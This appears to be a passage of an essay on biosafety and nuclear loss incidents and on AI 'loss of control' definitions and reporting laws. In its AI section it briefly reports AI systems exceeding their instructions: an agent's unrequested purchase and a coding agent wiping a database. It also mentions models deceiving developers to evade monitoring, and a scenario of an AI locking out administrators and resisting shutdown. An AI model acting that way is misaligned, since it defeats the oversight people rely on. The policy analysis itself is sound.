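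The absence of illness is better evidence than the number of releases, because an illness can reveal a release that everyone missed, as it did in Birmingham in 1978. But by the same calculation as for the nuclear accidents, 231 releases with exposure and no illness are compatible with a risk of illness of up to about 1.3% per release, and many of the people exposed had preventive treatment. Since 2003, the programme has also recorded no deaths among laboratory workers, and no illnesses or deaths among the general public, from work with these agents in regulated laboratories, but this leaves out workers who fell ill and recovered.

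### Radioactive sources and the accident at Goiânia

Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of radioactive material to treat cancer, sterilize equipment and inspect welds. A stray capsule can kill people, but it does not multiply, and searchers with the right detector can find it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also defines loss by what the holder knows. Under its rules, material is "lost or missing" if its location is unknown, which includes a shipment that has not arrived and cannot be readily traced. The reporting duty in 10 CFR 20.2201 depends on how the missing amount compares with a reference quantity listed for each radioactive substance. The holder must telephone immediately on learning that at least 1,000 times this quantity is missing, if it seems that members of the public could be exposed. If more than ten times the quantity is missing, the holder has 30 days to report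 and need only report what is still missing by then.

So a small loss of radioactive material need not be reported if the material is recovered soon enough, but a lost select agent must be reported even if it is found. For caesium-137, a common source material, the reference quantity is 10 microcuries. A firm that misplaces a one-millicurie source and finds it behind a cabinet two weeks later need not report it under this section. A laboratory that does the same with a vial of plague bacteria has to tell the government and the police. The difference is reasonable because someone could have grown more of the bacteria while the vial was missing, which is impossible with caesium. For radioactive material, as for select agents, the reporting period starts only when the holder learns of the loss.

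The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses broader terms. An *orphan source* is a radioactive source that is not under regulatory control, either because it never was or because somebody abandoned, lost, misplaced, stole or improperly transferred it. Material *out of regulatory control* is nuclear or other radioactive material that should be under control but isn't, because the controls failed or never existed. Both terms describe a condition, so they can apply to a source that nobody ever lost.

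The accident at Goiânia, in Brazil, shows why this is useful. At the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing 1,375 curies of caesium-137. It did not tell the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. In September 1987, two men looking for scrap took the source from the old building and sold it to a scrapyard. Somebody broke the capsule open. The powder inside glowed blue in the dark, and people gave bits of it to friends and relatives. Several fell ill, but doctors did not at first recognize the cause. The scrapyard owner's wife began to suspect the powder and took what was left of the source to a clinic, and on 29 September a physicist found out what it was. Four people died, and the authorities found 249 people contaminated among the roughly 112,000 they checked.

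The clinic abandoned the source nearly two years before the men removed it, and no one identified it until about two weeks after the removal. While it sat in the clinic, it was not lost or missing under the American definition, because its owners knew exactly where they had left it. Under the IAEA's definition, it was an orphan source from the day they abandoned it, when an inspector could still have collected it intact.

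### Forgotten vials and the rules of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent argument over US biosafety has been about which experiments to allow. President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on such work, which was due to take effect on 6 May. Institutions that break the new terms can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

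The select agent rules already restrict a few experiments. The restriction on giving an agent a drug resistance it does not acquire naturally goes back to the biologists' letter of 1974. In 2024, the programme received two requests for restricted experiments, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved them. The executive order did not change what counts as a theft, loss or release.

The proposed change to the reporting rules concerns select agents found in places not registered to hold them, the laboratory equivalent of orphan sources. There have been at least 100 such cases since the rules took effect in 2003, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws of a Federal Register notice of 8 September 2026. Some vials had belonged to researchers who had left. Others had outdated names on their labels,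 or came from work that had stopped decades before the rules existed. Registered laboratories have to keep their records for only three years, and a frozen vial can easily outlast those records.

A forgotten vial fits badly into the three reportable events. Nobody has stolen it, and it has not got out. The CDC's 2024 proposal would define a loss as the inability to account for an agent that the holder *knows* it has, so the vial would not be lost either. The proposal adds a separate term, *discovery*, for finding an agent that the holder did not know about. Loss and discovery are opposite mismatches between the records and the freezer:

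| | In the records | Not in the records |
|---|---|---|
| **In the freezer** | Accounted for | Discovery |
| **Not in the freezer** | Loss | Nobody notices anything |

The bottom right-hand corner includes the worst case, in which someone has taken a forgotten vial. No reporting duty can help in that case, but finding the vial before anyone takes it would prevent it.

Under the September 2026 proposal, anyone who has an unregistered agent without an exemption would have to report it immediately. The report would go on a new form, APHIS/CDC Form 6, because the existing form is for thefts, losses and releases. Comments are open until 9 November 2026.

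Holding an unregistered agent is itself a violation that can bring civil or criminal penalties, so a worker who reports finding one may be reporting an offence by their own employer. A question in the 2020 training describes a worker in an unregistered laboratory who finds four vials of a weakened strain of anthrax during a routine freezer search. The right answer is to move the vials to a secure freezer and call the programme. One wrong answer is to throw them out with the ordinary laboratory waste, and a worker who did that could be fairly confident that nobody would find out.

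## 2003 to 2014: escapes and losses that were found late

People can discover in three ways that something dangerous has escaped or been lost. They can take an *inventory*, comparing what is there with what should be there. They can get an *alarm* from a sensor or test that responds to the breach itself. If neither works, they find out from the *harm*, when a person or an animal falls ill. Official inquiries into five cases between 2003 and 2014 reconstructed what failed, who noticed and how long detection took.

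### SARS infections in three laboratories

In July 2003, the WHO announced that the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed nearly 800 people, was over. Within ten months, staff had caught the virus at laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

The Singapore patient was a doctoral student who had gone to a government laboratory in August to work on West Nile virus. He had a fever three days later, and doctors confirmed SARS about 16 days after his visit. According to the paperwork, he had never handled the SARS virus, but the laboratory also worked with it, and it had contaminated his samples.

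In December, a researcher in Taipei cleaned up leaked waste in a transport chamber without adequate protection. He flew to a conference, developed a fever and waited several days before going to hospital. Tests found SARS about 11 days after the clean-up.

The Beijing SARS outbreak was worse. Staff at the National Institute of Virology had treated the virus with chemicals and taken it out of high containment, but nobody had confirmed that the treatment worked. A graduate student fell ill on 25 March 2004, and the authorities didn't report a suspected case until 22 April. Nine people caught the disease, and the student's mother, who had nursed her, died.

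In all three cities, the illness was the first sign of a breach. China issued national regulations for laboratories handling pathogens in November 2004, and Singapore passed a law on biological agents in 2005.

### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright

The Pirbright site in Surrey was the only place in the United Kingdom authorized to work with live foot-and-mouth virus. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and the vaccine company Merial shared the site. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reported that in July 2007 the institute was using small amounts of one strain while Merial was growing 12,000 litres of it.

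The institute and Merial both disinfected their liquid waste and sent it through shared pipes to a plant that treated it again with caustic soda. Merial's first treatment probably left some virus alive, so the pipes were officially part of the site's highest level of containment. They were also old and very likely leaking. The institute, Merial and the environment department, Defra, had discussed replacing them for years without finding the money.

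Spratt thought the most likely explanation was that virus leaked into the soil and contractors' vehicles carried it to a farm about 4.5 kilometres from the site. But he had no experimental proof of the leak, and he warned that the cause might never be established. He also could not tell which laboratory the virus came from. Its genetic sequence differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the institute's at six.

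Somebody noticed sick cattle on 29 July, and officials confirmed the disease on 3 August. Vets estimated from the age of the animals' sores that the virus had reached the farm between 12 and 25 July, so confirmation came 9 to 22 days after it arrived. Merial's site director agreed that live virus was probably getting into the pipes, but the institute's safety officer apparently did not know this.

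Callaghan (2007), in *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens*, reports early estimates that put the cost above £100 million. He found that nobody was clearly responsible for the safety of the whole site. Defra licensed and inspected the site, but also funded about 65% of the institute's work there. Callaghan concluded that an independent inspector who had seen Merial's letters about the drains would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked. He recommended moving inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, which took them over in 2008.

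### Six warheads and 36 hours

At Minot, the failed safeguard was a series of custody checks. A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the rack of missiles was not the one on the plan but did not tell his supervisor, according to a list of failures that Senator Carl Levin read out at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). An Air Force general called Levin's account "pretty accurate".

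According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the missiles went unnoticed for roughly 36 hours, including nine on the tarmac at Barksdale before the convoy crew there checked them.

The Air Force told the senators that the weapons had been "secure and always in the hands of America's airmen". Levin asked whether the pilots had known what they were carrying, and the general conceded they had not. He also confirmed that Minot had not posted the extra guards required for an aircraft with nuclear weapons aboard. The Air Force did not guard the warheads as nuclear weapons because it believed they were dummies, so one undetected mistake had disabled a second safeguard.

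Afterwards, the Air Force counted every nuclear weapon in its custody. The Defense Science Board recommended bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers, storing nuclear weapons separately from dummies, and requiring the wing commander to approve every move out of the storage area.

An officer told Kristensen off the record that the Air Force had given the event no formal designation because it did not quite know what to call it.

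### Anthrax at the CDC

On 5 June 2014, a scientist in a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared extracts of anthrax bacteria to test a faster way of identifying them. The method came from colleagues who worked with *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms tough spores that can survive chemicals, according to the agency's internal inquiry (CDC, 2014).

The scientist spread samples on nutrient plates after ten minutes of treatment and checked for growth a day later, although the *Brucella* laboratory waited two days. Nothing had grown, so the extracts went to laboratories with weaker containment. By then, the extracts had spent 24 hours in the chemicals.

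The plates should then have gone into a sterilizing oven, but its door was hard to open, so the scientist put them back in the incubator. On 13 June, a colleague who came to throw them out found anthrax growing on one. According to the CDC, nobody would have discovered the incident if the oven door had opened normally.

The laboratory reported the growth immediately, but its staff had been moving the extracts since 6 June. Managers struggled to work out who had been near the extracts, partly because people had followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards. Doctors recommended preventive treatment to 42 people. Nobody fell ill, and the CDC thought exposure extremely unlikely.

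In later tests, 24 hours of treatment killed nearly all of 50,000 spores but left enough alive to form four colonies. A clean plate is weak evidence at such a low survival rate. If a plate receives $n$ treated spores and a share $s$ survive, the chance of seeing no growth is roughly

$$P(\text{no growth}) = e^{-ns}.$$

With a survival rate of $s = 4/50{,}000$, a plate of 5,000 treated spores would show no growth about 67% of the time. A batch of 500,000 spores treated the same way would still contain about 40 live ones.

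The same laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2006. It then required its chief scientist to sign for such transfers, but the rule covered only DNA preparations, and the 2014 extracts were of protein. This time the CDC stopped all biological material from leaving its high-containment laboratories and decided to require both the sender and the recipient to confirm that a sample was dead. It handed the outside investigation to the Department of Agriculture to avoid a conflict of interest, because the CDC regulates other laboratories that handle anthrax, according to Lincoln Daily News (2014).

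### Smallpox in a storeroom

On 1 July 2014, a scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration was clearing a cold storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move. The scientist found six sealed glass vials marked as variola, the smallpox virus, among old cardboard boxes. The vials probably dated from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them.

Under an international agreement, only the CDC in Atlanta and a laboratory in Koltsovo, Russia, may hold smallpox. Governments had destroyed or handed over their other known stocks by the early 1980s, but nobody had declared the Bethesda vials. The glass had stayed intact, so the failure was in the inventory, which had never included the vials.

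The White House then asked federal laboratories to search their stores. In its search, the NIH found plague bacteria, botulinum toxin and a bottle of ricin about a century old.

### How long the discoveries took

| Case | Delay runs from | Delay | Way of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore | The student's laboratory visit | About 16 days | Harm |
| SARS, Taipei | The clean-up | About 11 days | Harm |
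| SARS, Beijing | The first known illness | At least 4 weeks | Harm |
| Pirbright | Infection of the first farm | 9 to 22 days | Harm |
| Minot | Removal from storage | About 36 hours | Inventory check on arrival |
| CDC anthrax | The first transfer | 7 days | Alarm, by luck |
| Smallpox vials | Compulsory registration in 2003 | About 11 years | Inventory, by chance |

These starting points are not equivalent. Nobody knows when the Beijing student was exposed or when the Pirbright pipes began to leak, so both delays may have been longer. The smallpox delay could just as well be counted from the early 1980s, which would make it three decades.

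In several of these cases, the responsible body believed throughout that it had control. The Air Force thought its warheads were in storage, the CDC scientists thought their anthrax was dead, and the US government thought all its smallpox was in Atlanta. A duty to report "upon discovery" did not apply until someone noticed the problem. The CDC laboratory met the deadline by reporting its anthrax on the day it found the growth, but by then the material had been outside high containment for a week.

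Inventory checks can put a limit on this delay. If checks take place at intervals of $T$ and each has a chance $q$ of finding a loss that has already happened, the average delay is

$$T\left(\frac{1}{q} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A yearly check that always succeeds takes six months on average to find a loss, and one that succeeds half the time takes 18 months. For the Bethesda vials, the chance of success, $q$, was zero under any check that only compared the freezer with the official list. Someone had to open the boxes and look for items that were not on the list.

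An alarm can be much faster, but only if it monitors the barrier that fails. Pirbright had good air filters, and investigators found no fault in them that could explain the outbreak, but no instrument warned of the leaking pipes.

Waiting for harm is the least satisfactory way to find an escape or loss. The delay depends on the organism's incubation period and how easily doctors recognize the disease. Some losses cause no harm, as with the missiles and the smallpox vials. When people do fall ill, somebody still has to connect the illness with the laboratory.

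### Whether the remedies worked

The inquiries mostly recommended more counting, proof that supposedly dead samples were dead, and inspectors independent of the organization they inspected. The evidence that these measures find problems is stronger than the evidence that they prevent them.

The searches of 2014 worked, but a count misses any items left out of it. After Minot, the Air Force counted all its nuclear weapons but not all related parts. It had mistakenly shipped components of intercontinental missiles to Taiwan in 2006 and realized this only in March 2008, months after it had finished counting the weapons. The shipment was one of the two incidents that led to the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management.

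Laboratories had a poor early record of inactivating pathogens. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent out as dead. Investigators found that suspect shipments from Dugway had reached nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office counted 21 incidents of incomplete inactivation since 2003. The select agent programme had initially identified only ten of them. New federal rules in 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods and certify each inactivated sample.

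The effect of those rules is hard to measure because they also make laboratories test more, which turns up more failures. But good evidence supports requiring the recipient to do a second test. Recipients discovered the live anthrax in both 2006 and 2015, and the receiving crew at Barksdale found the warheads. A recipient who does a fresh test does not have to rely on the sender's mistaken belief.

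Independent inspection is even harder to assess. The British government accepted all of Spratt's and Callaghan's recommendations that applied to it, according to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Written Evidence*. Pirbright had a second accidental leak in November 2007, before the change of inspector. A later official review blamed poor communication at the site, according to The Irish Times' *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (2008).

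No known outbreak has come from Pirbright since, but there had also been a long quiet spell before 2007. Callaghan mentions only one earlier outbreak near the site that investigators attributed to it, in 1960. If the underlying rate was one in 47 years and nothing improved, the chance of 19 years without an outbreak would be

$$e^{-19/47} \approx 0.67.$$

The quiet period is therefore what one would probably see even if the new inspectors had achieved nothing.

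Inspections can be frequent but still poor. The Senate Armed Services Committee heard that Minot usually received favourable reports before 2007, partly because units knew of some inspections up to 18 months ahead and could put forward their best people. Reviewers recommended giving little or no notice. Inside Defense reported that the Defense Science Board also wanted inspectors to stop teaching during inspections.

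The Board returned to the subject three and a half years after Minot. It found progress but also serious remaining problems, and it recommended fewer inspections, according to Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*. Fewer inspections can help because a unit that is always preparing for inspectors has less time for its ordinary work. General Larry Welch, who led the Board's inquiry into Minot, told senators that the military had corrected earlier deficiencies too, but the fixes "didn't endure".

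### SARS-CoV-2 and an escape nobody can confirm

In Birmingham in 1978, investigators could point to a laboratory because smallpox no longer circulated anywhere else. At Pirbright, the outbreak strain was an old one that was not thought to exist in nature and closely matched the site's own stocks. Investigators have neither kind of evidence for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Related viruses circulate in wild bats, and nobody has shown that any laboratory held the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the pandemic.

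Scientists who favour a natural origin think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan. Many of the earliest known patients lived near the market, including some with no known link to it. Swabs from stalls there contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Critics reply that doctors may have looked hardest for cases around the market, and that the swabs don't show that the animals were infected. Nobody has found an infected animal from before the outbreak.

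The case for a laboratory origin starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses and did some of its work at modest containment levels. In 2018, it was a partner in an American grant proposal to engineer bat coronaviruses with a feature that SARS-CoV-2 also has. The funder rejected the proposal, and there is no public evidence that anyone did the work. A laboratory origin would not require engineering, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or growing samples. The institute denies having had the virus and says that its staff tested negative for antibodies.

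US intelligence agencies disagree too. The FBI leans toward a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA lean the same way with low confidence. In a 2023 assessment, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward natural exposure, also with low confidence. China's government rejects a leak from Wuhan and has suggested that the virus may have emerged elsewhere.

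None of the three ways of detecting a loss has settled the question. Outside investigators have not had full access to the institute's inventories and laboratory notebooks. Even complete records might not reveal a virus the staff did not know they had, as in Singapore in 2003. There is no public record of an alarm. The harm appeared in Wuhan's hospitals in December 2019, but genetic estimates put the first human infections up to two months earlier. Because many infections are mild, the first patients doctors noticed were probably not the first people infected.

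The lack of an incident report counts as evidence against an escape, but how much depends on how likely a report would have been. If a laboratory notices a share $d$ of its escapes and discloses a share $r$ of those it notices, then

$$\text{odds of an escape after silence} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - dr).$$

A lab's silence halves the odds of an escape if the lab would have noticed and disclosed half of its escapes, but lowers them by only a tenth if it would have disclosed one in ten. People who disagree about the origin of the Wuhan outbreak often also disagree about $r$, the share of escapes the lab would have noticed and disclosed.

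In June 2025, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured natural spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. The group was not unanimous. One member resigned shortly before publication and three others asked for their names to be removed from the report.

China had not provided some of the material the group requested, including hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and details of the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. The group's chair, Marietta Venter, said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident without this information. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said all hypotheses had to remain under consideration.

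## From 2023: how AI policy came to define loss of control

In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety policy built around "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of US laboratories. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Such a model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be too unreliable to help much or no better than what a search engine could find. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act on their own. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels as models approached them.

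### What Anthropic took from biosafety

Anthropic borrowed the principle, adopted by biologists at Asilomar in 1975, that precautions should grow with the danger. It also promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it lacked the safeguards required for the next level. Biology laboratories follow a similar rule and may not handle Ebola in a room built for harmless bacteria.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels did not adopt any biosafety definition of an escape. US laboratories report escapes to a government office, using a form with a separate box for each barrier that a pathogen might pass. The AI Safety Levels had no such form or office, and no outside inspector. Anthropic wrote the levels, tested its own models and judged the results.

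The two kinds of containment also have different purposes. A laboratory keeps a pathogen away from everyone except a few trained staff, whereas an AI company wants millions of people to use its model. The company locks away the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. This is more like keeping custody of a warhead than containing a pathogen. Anthropic first activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. They consisted of tighter security for the weights and measures to stop the model from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and neither was mainly meant to catch an agent leaving its sandbox.

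Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still ties stronger safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability, but it dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Few biosafety officers would accept competition as a reason for a laboratory to proceed before its containment facilities were finished.

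### Definitions that describe a risk

Other bodies did try to define loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, used the term in 2025 for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition kept this recovery condition but reworded it, so that regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. This is a little clearer, since a path can be clear but ruinous, such as switching off every data centre in a country.

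The word "anyone's" also narrows the definition. If a criminal gang steals a model and the gang controls it, the theft doesn't count as loss of control, whereas the theft of a nuclear weapon would be an Empty Quiver.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition doesn't require harm and has no condition about whether control can be recovered, so its breadth depends heavily on how "reliably" is interpreted. Stix and colleagues point out that a user whose model cheats on a test has arguably failed to direct it reliably. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.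 Google DeepMind soon used very similar wording when, in September 2025, it extended its safety framework to models that might interfere with an operator's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, according to Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*.

The broadest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would assess how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. A system meets the definition if it does any one of the following:

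- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from its operators' rules;
- alters safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown;
- "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

Under a literal reading, a chatbot that writes 300 words when told to write 200 meets the first test. A lawyer could argue that "otherwise" implies the earlier items must also be harmful to humanity, which would make this one of the strictest definitions in use instead of one of the loosest.

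*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, has a definition with two parts. The people overseeing a general-purpose AI that acts autonomously must have failed to "adequately constrain" it, and this must have had consequences that nobody intended and that are "potentially catastrophic". An agent that escapes oversight but does nothing further would therefore not count. The report found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that governments agree on a shared definition and consider making reporting mandatory. Its own definition does not set a threshold, because people can disagree during an emergency about what counts as "adequately" constrained or "potentially" catastrophic.

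Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The closest was a passage in the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 about a future AI that becomes self-aware, copies itself and competes with humanity for power. Li proposed a much more ordinary test, under which an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives humans intended, or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

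Li also borrowed two tests from international law that courts use to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group does. A state has *overall control* of a group if it helps to organize or plan the group's military actions as well as paying for or equipping it. It has *effective control* of a particular act if it gave direct orders for that act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests.

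The substitution is useful because it would separate the question of who answers for a system from the question of who ordered a particular act. A company that builds an agent, runs it and sets its task has something like overall control throughout. If the agent then breaks into a computer that nobody told it to touch, the company lacks effective control of the break-in. The tests for overall and effective control would not show whether anybody could have stopped the agent, because courts developed them to assign blame afterwards.

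### Incidents that companies must report

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on the day the two senators introduced their bill. It covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws:

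1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results when a "catastrophic risk" materializes. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.
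3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law does not define "loss of control". This matters less when the trigger is harm, because a death or injury usually makes it clear that something has happened, but investigators could still disagree about whether a loss of control caused it.

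The first item is the oddest compared with the older rules. A laboratory that discovers the theft of a plague vial must tell the government and the police immediately, but a company whose most powerful model is stolen has nothing to report under this item until the theft results in death or injury. By then the thieves may be running their copy on machines the company doesn't know about, so it may never connect the harm with its model.

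The deception item is a breach trigger and the only one of the four that needs no injury or damage, but it has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so misleading a customer is not enough. An agent that leaves an unsecured sandbox does not meet this condition if it deceives nobody. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it, so a model that lies to its developer during an ordinary coding test could qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary for clients, lists the other three kinds of incident but omits this one. A company that relied on the summary would conclude that it had nothing to report until somebody was hurt or something was damaged.

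Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" but not "critical safety incident".

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, set a much wider test. A "safety incident" could be an event that provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. These events included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, unauthorized access to its weights, and a critical failure of technical or organizational controls, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The theft of a model could therefore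 have been reportable as soon as the company noticed it.

That version never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier article and adopts California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. It also sets penalties for large developers that fail to report, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

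Much of the lobbying was about the deadline. Hochul had proposed extending it from 72 hours to 15 days, but the compromise kept 72 hours, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The change in what triggers a report probably matters more, because companies now have far fewer events to report than under the first version, though they have to report them sooner than in California.

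New York's deadline is also slightly better designed. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The sensible reading is that the earlier of the two counts, since a developer could otherwise delay the deadline by putting off its determination. A developer might still claim that it can choose the later one. In both states, a developer that has noticed nothing still has no deadline, as under the pathogen rules.

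The EU Code sets separate deadlines for reporting "serious incidents". Signatories must send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category expressly includes a model's weights leaving the company, even if the model itself copied them out. This breach trigger covers the theft of weights, which California's first item covers only once somebody is hurt. The Code's definition of loss of control does not directly affect these deadlines, because it describes a risk that companies must assess in advance.

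The definitions answer the five questions about lost control as follows:

| Definition | Whose control? | What event counts? | Must it be irreversible? | Must the AI act? | Who must know, and by when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans' | Losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (breach) | No | No | The EU's AI Office, in 2 to 15 days, for serious incidents only |
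| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Anyone's | AI systems come to operate outside control (breach) | There must be no clear path back | It must be operating | Nobody |
| The same, 2026 | Anyone's | The same | Regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | It must be operating | Nobody |
| California, SB 53 | Not stated | Loss of control that causes death or injury (harm) | No | Not stated | The state, in 15 days; a suitable authority in 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
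| New York, RAISE Act | Not stated | The same as in California (harm) | No | Not stated | The state, in 72 hours; a suitable authority in 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Designers' or operators' | Any of seven kinds of behaviour (mostly breach) | No | Yes | No deadline in the definition |
| Somani and colleagues | Human overseers' | Oversight fails, with unintended consequences (breach and consequences) | No | Yes, autonomously | Nobody yet |
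| Tsinghua CISS | Humans' | The system departs from intended objectives, or humans cannot intervene (breach) | No | No | Nobody |

When the coding agent wiped a company's database against instructions, the incident clearly met the Hawley-Blumenthal and Tsinghua definitions of loss of control, and arguably the EU's. It does not meet either version of the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. Neither state's loss-of-control item would cover it, because nobody died or was injured.

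The broadest definitions of loss of control mostly come with no duty to report events. The two American laws that do impose a duty mostly require reports only after an injury. Pathogen rules require laboratories to report releases even when no one is harmed, and none of the 273 releases that US laboratories reported in 2024 made anyone ill.

### The Playbook's three degrees

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, wrote the *Playbook* because they thought officials could not act on definitions that differ this much. They warned that vague terms would encourage people to "cry wolf" over small failures and to miss the early signs of large ones.

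They first looked at how older fields used the term. In aviation, "loss of control" applies to an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path and to a drone that no longer obeys its remote pilot. In rules for space, it can describe a station that nobody can steer after it hits debris. Medicines regulators have used it for the spread of latent infections. The term also had uses in cybersecurity, road safety, defence and nuclear power. These meanings were too varied to yield a common one, and none of the fields had dealt with a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

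Stix and colleagues then turned to what AI researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters:

1. The work had to contain a scenario, either as a detailed story or as a detailed argument about how an AI system could cause some outcome.
2. The scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the International AI Safety Report's, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's, or that of the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities that also has a recovery condition. Forty scenarios passed.
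3. The outcome had to be concrete enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost. Twelve scenarios passed.

For half of the 12 scenarios, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest they made their own rough calculations. Four scenarios end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

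They wanted to place each scenario by its *severity*, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and its *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI system and the damage it has set going. From the resulting chart, they proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people can do it at a price. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
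- *Strict loss of control* is total and permanent, as in the four extinction scenarios.

In one of the bounded scenarios, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists and recovery is slow. This fits both the EU's definition and the International AI Safety Report's, because there was no clear way to regain control, even though people eventually did.

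The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2011 threshold for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

#### One estimate for two axes

The chart has a serious flaw. The researchers could not find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both axes. If a scenario costs $C$ dollars, its position is

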